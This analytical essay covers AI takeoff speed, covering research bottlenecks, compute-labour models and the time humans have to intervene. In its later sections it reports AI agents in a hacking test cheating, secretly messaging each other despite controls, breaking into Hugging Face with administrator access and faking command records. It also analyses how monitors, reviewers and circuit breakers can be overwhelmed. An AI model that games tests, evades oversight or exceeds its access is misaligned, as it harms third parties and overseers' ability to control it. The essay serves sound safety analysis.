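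More volunteers could have shortened part of the main trial. The researchers were waiting for enough people to catch the virus, and twice as many volunteers would have produced the same number of cases in about half the time. But each volunteer received two doses 28 days apart, and the regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose from at least half the participants. Those two waits added up to about three months, however many people joined.

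A factory takes about three months to make an advanced computer chip, building it layer by layer in more than a thousand steps. Engineers who find a serious mistake in the finished chip may have to correct the design and wait months for the next version. An AI could find the mistake in minutes, but the factory would still need most of those months to make the replacement.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that take in information and act 10 to 100 times faster than people. He wrote in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), that cells, animals and hardware run at their own speed and that experiments often have to be done one after another, but he still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

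In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed experience on real roads, which they could gather only as quickly as safety allowed. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

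In both accounts, the world outside the computer will often be the bottleneck, but they differ on how much of the present waiting is unavoidable. By Amdahl's law, Amodei's tenfold speedup is possible only if unavoidable waits make up no more than a tenth of the time that biological research takes today. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to go from the laboratory to approval, and most of that time is spent on trials in people, so AI would have to make the trials themselves much shorter.

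Amodei argues that AI could speed up clinical trials by finding more effective drugs, because trials are slow partly when drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many, which makes recruitment faster. A larger effect doesn't help much when the disease develops slowly, as with a treatment meant to prevent dementia ten years later. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for widespread use than for discovery, since one laboratory can adopt a new method long before a whole health service does.

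### How to wait less

Simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of many proteins in minutes or hours, where laboratory work could take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring, and researchers still have to check important predictions.

Simulations can also be slow. Programs that follow the motion of individual atoms usually advance about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, so simulating one millisecond of motion takes 500 billion steps, one after another. Even at a millionth of a second per step, the program would run for nearly six days. Shortcuts that skip most of the steps can be much faster, but researchers need a way to know when to trust them.

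Small tests also save time, and AI companies already depend on them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes how companies test ideas at various scales before committing to a final run. This works when results from small models carry over to large ones. For example, Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size changed in the same way during training in models with one billion and seven billion weights. Tests in cells and animals are a less reliable guide in medicine, where about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although most looked promising in those earlier tests.

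A good choice of experiments can save a lot of time. Suppose one of 1,000 ingredients kills a cell culture, and each test takes a day. A researcher who tests the ingredients one at a time may need 999 days. Testing half of the remaining ingredients together each day finds the harmful one in at most ten days. With ten cultures, the researcher can find it in one day by numbering the ingredients in binary and matching each culture to one digit. Each ingredient goes into the cultures where its number has a 1, so the cultures that die show which digits of the harmful ingredient's number are 1s.

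The one-day method works because the researcher can plan all ten cultures before seeing any results. It fails if two ingredients are harmful only together, or if the real cause isn't on the list. Testing whether a lower dose of the ingredient would be safe then takes at least another day.

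## What the delays mean for takeoff speed

AI research involves the same delays as other work, but it produces better AI, which can do the next round of research faster. Most arguments for a fast takeoff, a quick move from roughly human ability to far beyond it, rest on this feedback loop. By October 2026, one leading company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason. Whether the loop can run much faster than that depends on its slowest step.

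### Once around the loop

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published much of the work on this loop. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three ways for AI to speed up its own development: improving software, designing better chips and helping to produce more chips. Most of the argument is about software, because chips take months to make, while new software can go into use on existing hardware within days. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating without extra hardware.

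*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own use of agents, uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Suppose one round takes a team ten days: a day to choose an idea, a day to design the test, three days to write the code, four to run it and one to study the result. If an AI did every step except the run instantly, the round would take four days instead of ten. That is 2.5 times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from shorter runs.

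A feedback loop that had to wait months for each new model would complete only a few cycles a year. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine this delay and the computing power needed for experiments, and find possible ways around both. Some improvements don't need a new model, because developers can train an existing one further or write better software around it. Training runs could also get shorter as research advances, if developers use efficiency gains to save time. For example, if a new method halves the arithmetic, the same chips can train an equally good model in half the time.

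People are another slow step for now. In OpenAI's data up to August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. From January to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. An agent that gets stuck overnight may have to wait until somebody comes to work.

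Better AI can reduce this delay by doing more AI research on the same chips and by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these effects separately. The second matters more when the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes them, along with data, which could also run short.

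### Why speed and copies are not interchangeable

Economists often assume that the output of parallel researchers grows as their number raised to a power below one. For n copies that each run s times as fast as before, this gives:

research gain = s × n^λ

With λ at 0.5, a thousand copies make progress 32 times as fast as a single copy. A hundred copies that each run at ten times the speed generate the same number of tokens a day as the thousand, but make progress 100 times as fast as the single copy.

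The faster group does better because a copy running at ten times the speed can apply what it learns from one piece of work to the next, while ten slower copies working in parallel can't and may all try the same obvious idea.

The formula also implies how much more it is worth paying for speed. When λ is 0.5, a copy that runs s times faster is worth s² ordinary copies. Because it also writes s times as many tokens, each token is worth up to s times the ordinary price. A research group would therefore gain from OpenAI's 14-times-faster service at any price below 14 times the standard price per token. Erdil's fastest setup for Llama 405B would not be worth its cost, since it doubles the speed, which justifies at most twice the price per token, but costs about 170 times as much per token.

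All this assumes that the copies don't spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones introduced λ in the 1990s in models of economic growth. Its nickname is the "stepping on toes" parameter, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the same kind of model to AI:

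rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

λ is difficult to measure separately from φ. Suppose research effort and algorithm quality have both grown by 20% a year for a long time. Setting λ to 1 and φ to 0 fits this history exactly, but so does setting both to 0.5. Economists can learn only the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from steady growth, and it is 1 in both cases. To separate the two exponents, they need a sudden change in the number of researchers, or they have to rely on judgement. The 0.5 in the example is such a judgement, and no direct measurement for AI researchers seems to exist.

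Results from teams of agents provide a rough check. Moonshot AI's 4.5-fold speedup from using up to 100 subagents corresponds to an exponent of about 0.33. In the search for designs of an exotic electronic state, going from 18 agents to 48 halved the time, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7. But these figures measure how soon one task was finished, and the second comes from just two runs.

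The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is more useful than λ alone for judging whether an explosion is possible. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles the number of copies those chips can run. Leaving aside the need for experiments, progress then accelerates if the ratio is above 1, or equivalently if φ + λ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu cite 2024 work by Erdil and others that found this possible, on imperfect evidence that varied between fields. According to the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, both of Forethought's main papers on the subject draw heavily on closely related estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The two papers therefore don't independently confirm each other.

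Progress can accelerate and still take years. If φ + λ is 1.1, each doubling of algorithm quality takes 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the whole series would take about seven and a half years, though software would reach some practical limit first. If the sum is 1.5, the series would take about 20 months. If it is 0.9, progress slows down, with each doubling taking 7% longer than the last.

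### Cooks and ovens

In a busy kitchen with one oven, a second cook helps a lot, but the hundredth mostly waits for the oven. AI research has a similar problem if researchers need chips to test their ideas. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields:

research output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, both measured as multiples of their present amounts. The factors of ½ give them equal weight. The substitution parameter ρ measures how well one can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are fully interchangeable, and the lower ρ is, the less one can make up for a shortage of the other.

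If compute stays fixed at K = 1 while AI makes labour abundant, a negative ρ limits how far output can grow. L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so output approaches (½)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times present output, when ρ = −0.4, and 2^5, or 32 times, when ρ = −0.2.

| Research labour | Output when ρ = −0.4 | Output when ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.4 | 1.4 |
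| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 |

Limited compute also makes faster thinking less valuable. A thousand copies at ordinary speed provided 32 times the labour, and a hundred copies at ten times the speed provided 100 times. With ρ at −0.4, they produce only 3.2 and 3.9 times the research. Whitfill and Wu are more pessimistic about parallel work because they apply λ to labour and compute together, which would lower the two ceilings to 2.4 and 5.7 with λ at 0.5.

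The ceiling depends heavily on giving labour and compute equal weights. With those weights, the formula implies that a company with OpenAI's chips but a single, slow researcher could never do more than 5.7 times as much research, even if it hired thousands of brilliant people. That limit is absurdly low, because one person could hardly use the chips. Choosing the weights therefore requires evidence about whether real companies are now shorter of labour or of compute. Compute has grown much faster than staff, which suggests that labour may be scarcer than the equal weights imply. If so, the ceiling is higher.

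### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to use AI companies' purchases to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. The price of computation fell steeply between 2014 and 2024 while researchers' pay rose. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of this response and equals 1/(1 − ρ). The ceilings of 5.7 and 32 correspond to σ values of 0.71 and 0.83, and there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more.

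The study has 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Its first estimate of σ is 2.58. That would make labour a very good substitute for compute, so a large supply of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on the same chips.

The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. On this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would require φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider such a φ fairly implausible, because progress would then have exploded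 even with a constant number of human researchers.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs take up only a minority of development compute suggests the ratio is too low. A constant error would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. Such a change could badly distort the second estimate, because assuming a fixed ratio implies that companies had enough compute for the same number of near-frontier experiments every year.

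The staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job adverts and salary websites. The data end in 2024, before AI agents did much research. They can show how companies combined people with chips, but an AI workforce thousands of times larger would be far outside the range of the data.

### The best case for a fast takeoff

Even the best-known scenario of a fast takeoff includes severe bottlenecks. In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain gets the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Later in the story, 300,000 copies of a better model run at 50 times human speed and progress becomes about 50 times as fast, though the company is still short of compute for experiments.

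The second workforce is ten times the size of the first, measured as copies multiplied by speed. Yet progress is more than twelve times as fast, which is surprising if extra labour brings diminishing returns. Most of the gain must come from the new model's better judgement, since in the story it is a better AI researcher than any human.

The thinking speeds themselves are no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's Ultrafast service already reaches 90 times human speed by Steinhardt's measure.

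The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave judgement a larger role in a later model. In that model, coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and "research taste" determines how much it learns from each one. Taste multiplies the whole result, so if better choices tripled what researchers learned from each experiment, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to 17 with the same number of chips.

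Researchers can also design experiments that use less compute. An AI with plenty of time to think could design better small-scale tests, catch bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a term for extrapolating from small models to large ones. A company that can trust results from models a thousandth of the leading size can run a thousand times as many experiments. A constant gain doesn't change their conclusion, but an AI that kept getting better at extrapolating could get around the compute shortage.

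Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, counts compute bottlenecks among the strongest objections to such an explosion. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. They measure years of progress at recent rates, which include progress from more chips. These odds apply once AI has fully automated AI research, which no company had achieved by December 2026.

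### The best case against

Sceptics can accept that AI lets researchers run experiments with less compute and still doubt that this speeds up AI progress. Better algorithms let a company do more with its research chips, but they also let it train a stronger leading model with its other chips. If new ideas have to be tested at the size of that stronger model, the tests grow as fast as the company's capacity to run them. Whitfill and Wu's second model makes this assumption, so in it, better algorithms never increase the number of full-size experiments a company can run on a fixed number of chips.

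These delays would be a problem mainly for ideas that don't carry over from small models to large ones. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common those are. Some faults appear only at full size, so even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for a long training run to find them.

Slow feedback may also limit how well a model develops research taste. A computer can check code or a proof quickly, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then the answer may be a matter of opinion. A model therefore gets far less feedback on its choice of research directions than on its code.

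Some evidence suggests that judgement lags behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's report on how capable public models are at skills that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an exercise in which models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these are public models, and the attacks on HAWK and AES show that AI can have valuable new ideas when it can check them.

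### What OpenAI's agents get done

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI linked this to its coding agents but noted that its compute supply had also grown a great deal, so the increase wasn't due to the agents alone. The company described compute as a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. It also expected overall progress to speed up less than coding or experiments.

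A November update, subtitled "The jagged frontier", measures what the agents achieved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take an unaided person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day. The results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models.

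If all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks and people did the ones AI failed at their usual speed, a 46% success rate would make research at most 1.85 times as fast. At the March success rate, the limit would be only 1.3 times. For a project that spent half its time on training runs and half on code for running models, the limit would be about 2.1 times. If AI could do all the work on training runs, the limit would rise only to 2.7 times, because people would still have to do three quarters of the work on code for running models.

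Real gains could be larger or smaller than this. A failed attempt may leave useful code, but people have to check the successful ones. The sample of tasks also changes. Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which hides some of the improvement, and they may never give agents the tasks that look hopeless.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit forecasts of an imminent takeoff. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply for the same models. The benchmark figure is 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario is too optimistic by a factor of more than 100 in both cases. For the leading models of 1 September, the trend implied 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's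 central estimate, so that estimate is about 12 minutes.

The gap is real, but an 80% threshold may exaggerate it. Benchmark designers check that their tasks are possible, while a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody can fix. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Even so, forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of a real research task are probably much too fast.

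### Whether research as a whole has sped up

Surveys and code counts suggest that individual researchers have become faster. In a survey by METR (2026), people said AI had made them about three times as fast and multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt gains that large. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was 1.4 times as fast with AI at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast some months later.

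Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers get more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. One way to get a figure like Kwa's is to assume that code counts for a third of research output and that the inputs multiply together, so eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or two, times the output. But people also write more code when it becomes easier to write, including code that isn't worth much.

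Anthropic has also reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken strictly, this would mean the company would be equally happy with its staff using AI or with staff who had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

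The best measurement of the pace of progress comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If that share is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

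This counts against the idea that extra labour achieves nothing without extra chips, though Anthropic may also have had more compute for experiments. It doesn't show a runaway feedback loop. METR found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

The figure is also uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, the kind at which AI does best, and many of its benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This means outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

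Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

Progress has also accelerated for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Agents were doing very little research then. A single new method can therefore produce a jump as large as the one at Anthropic without leading to another.

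The measurements so far provide little evidence about which side is right about the ceiling. Doubling research labour multiplies output by about 1.4 whether ρ is −0.4 or −0.2. Ten times the labour multiplies output by 2.4 if ρ is −0.4 and by 2.8 if it is −0.2, a smaller difference than METR's margin of error. The two values imply very different results only at a hundred or a thousand times the labour. A company could find out sooner by varying how much compute its researchers get for experiments and comparing their progress.

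## How much time people have to intervene

Even in a takeoff that lasts years, people might have only hours to stop a particular attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within 18 hours of the first breach, they had administrator access to some of its systems. Hugging Face needed about 58 hours to lock them out, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that the agents were its own.

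Whether people can intervene depends on two clocks. One measures how long an AI needs to plan and act, and the other how long people need to respond. If both start at the first sign that somebody could have seen, then:

time to spare = time until the damage is done − (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop it)

Suppose a lasagne takes ten minutes to go from slightly too brown to burnt. If the cook smells it after four minutes, then takes one minute to check the oven and another to find the gloves, there are about four minutes to spare. If the cook is in the garden for fifteen minutes, finding the gloves faster won't save the lasagne.

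### How fast an AI can take over a network

The UK AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over its hardest range in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

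| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If it had started at 6 p.m., when the staff went home, it would have finished before midnight. A median run started at the same time would have finished at 9:24 the next morning, about when they returned. With GPT-6 Astra, a median run started on Friday evening would have lasted until Sunday lunchtime.

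The AI Security Institute spent five months building this range and did not deliberately include a way in. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The first model to complete an easier range, Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April, in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the easier range would take human experts 20 hours. They would presumably need longer for the harder one, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably faster than human experts, but the comparison is indirect.

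These times are for an attacker that met no resistance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from attempting such attacks. A model that had to avoid being noticed might need to work much more slowly.

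But faster hardware could shorten these times. Suppose an operator made GPT-6.2 Astra write 14 times faster, as OpenAI's Ultrafast service does with GPT-5.6 Sol. If writing took up 88% of the time, as it seems to in office tasks, the median would drop from 15.4 hours to about 2 hours 45 minutes. If writing took up 40%, as in everyday coding, the median would still be nearly ten hours.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

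The agents in the July incident were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Many of the tasks could not be solved as intended, and some agents started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents from communicating, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

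*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI's own technical report covers the company's response. Some of the exact times come from Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

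| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal OpenAI service | Investigated an alert but let the test run |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service | Took it offline |
| 7 July | | Restarted the tests |
| 8 July, 23:00 | Set up the main message board | |
| 11 July, 04:40 | First breached Hugging Face | |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Ran their own code on its servers | |
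| 11 July, 22:43 | Gained administrator access | |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Mostly stopped running | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | Hugging Face had cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19 July | Went deeper into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link and began containment |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all use of the main model |

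The agents organised themselves quickly, and three hours after the first message, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages. They then took about two days to find a way into Hugging Face, partly because they had to wait for people. On 10 July they asked for access to private datasets, and some requests went unanswered. Hugging Face later reconstructed only 1,135 actions from that day.

It reconstructed 7,677 from the next day, or one every 11 seconds on average. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI said the agents went from running code in one place to controlling whole groups of machines in under 13 hours. A defender who noticed the attack only once it was moving quickly had much less time to intervene than the two days of searching might suggest.

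Luck helped contain the attack. Most of the agents, including those coordinating the others, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so this can't have been its response. Hugging Face still had to deal with the remaining agents, and it recorded 3,892 actions that day.

### Where the people's time went

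The first breach happened on a Saturday, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on the Monday. Several of its security systems detected signs of the attack, but according to noze, nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's security responders had a warning two weeks before the breach. On 27 June, a day after agents took control of the internal service, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. They understood a good part of what was happening, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and it continued.

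After the outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and they took the service offline the next day. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and tests resumed on 7 July. The incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered, and the agents had a new board a day after the restart.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the responders too harshly. The June alert concerned an earlier test run and a different weakness, and an agent behaving oddly in a hacking test doesn't obviously mean that another company is in danger. But OpenAI says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

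Each company then spent days with only part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

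Stopping the agents took less time than understanding them, but it still required several steps. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### Reading as fast as an AI writes

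OpenAI's Ultrafast service writes up to 750 tokens a second, or about 560 words. If each person reads 4 words a second, monitoring one copy's reasoning at that speed would take about 140 people at a time, or about 420 to cover the whole day in eight-hour shifts. At an ordinary 53 tokens a second, it would still take ten people at a time.

One reader would need 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, to read an hour of the fast copy's output. Splitting the text among 140 readers avoids the delay, but if a model mentions a password in one reader's passage and a plan to use it in another's, both readers may find nothing wrong.

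The July incident produced far more text than that. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 34 years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for most of the reading and think they could not otherwise have done a similar investigation in six days.

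AI monitors have an advantage because a language model reads much faster than it writes. A rack that reads a million tokens a second could in principle keep up with about 1,300 copies, each writing 750 tokens a second. A monitor loses some of this advantage if it has to reason about what it reads, because it has to write that reasoning out.

At Hugging Face, an AI system that sorts security alerts first flagged the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safety filters unexpectedly delayed this work. The company first tried leading commercial models, which blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It had to switch to an open model on its own computers, and now advises other companies to have one ready in advance.

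The automatic review system that OpenAI uses on its public products might also have helped. After the incident, OpenAI ran it on some of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. The system was not part of the July tests, which OpenAI ran without its usual safeguards in order to measure what the models could do.

### What still waits for a person

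After a monitor flags an action, a person still has to review it, and a monitor that watches many agents will also raise false alarms. Suppose it checks a million harmless actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, which makes 1,000 false alarms. If each takes a person five minutes to review, the reviews take about 83 hours, or a full working day for more than ten people. An alert about a real attack could easily wait in the queue for longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run takes.

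A second AI can go through the alerts, but people have to decide how much to trust it. The agents that Wijk and colleagues used produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that some of them had lied. The transcripts were also imperfect, because agents had faked the record of some commands in about 7% of them, though every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test.

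Shutting down a large experiment can waste days of work on expensive chips, so a company may want a person to approve it. Other decisions need someone outside the company. Hugging Face had to contact Modal, a cloud computing provider, to remove the agents from a Modal customer's system. A monitor at OpenAI could have raised the alarm in seconds, but it couldn't have cut off access on another company's machines.

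### What happened when trading got too fast

Financial markets have dealt with the same problem for longer. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the US regulators' joint report, an investment firm started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold more when other people traded more, regardless of price.

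Other programs soon began buying contracts and reselling them to one another. The resulting rise in trading volume made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although many individual shares kept falling for several minutes.

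Nobody could have worked out in five seconds what was wrong. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation, and economists still disagree about parts of it. The pause helped because it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another and gave buyers time to return.

Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital had no such pause. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update made its system send more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and needed investors to rescue it within days.

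Knight also had a warning that nobody acted on. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting about 90 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading went wrong, staff removed the new software from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. Responding faster would not have helped until somebody understood the fault.

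Stock exchanges now rely on circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. For most of the trading day in the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it again. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. People choose the limits in advance, when they have time to think, so no one has to decide during a crash whether to stop trading.

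An AI company could use a similar rule. If the alert on 27 June had automatically paused the test, it would have stayed paused until the staff had a reason to restart it. The company could have set this rule without predicting an attack on Hugging Face, as long as it considered control of an internal service serious enough for a pause.

But circuit breakers are harder to design for AI than for shares. An exchange can watch a price, but no single number measures how dangerous an agent's plan is. Frequent false alarms would tempt staff to raise the limits or switch the rule off, and a patient AI might stay below the limits. An exchange can also stop all trading on its own systems, while an operator can't pause an agent that is running outside the operator's systems.

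### Whether slow thinking gives people a chance

Limits on serial thinking may give people time to intervene. If a plan is too complicated for one forward pass, the model has to write part of it down, which takes time and leaves text for a monitor to read. The model then has to try things and wait for results, which leaves traces on other computers. If an AI needs three days of reasoning and experiments before it can do serious harm, people have three days to catch it.

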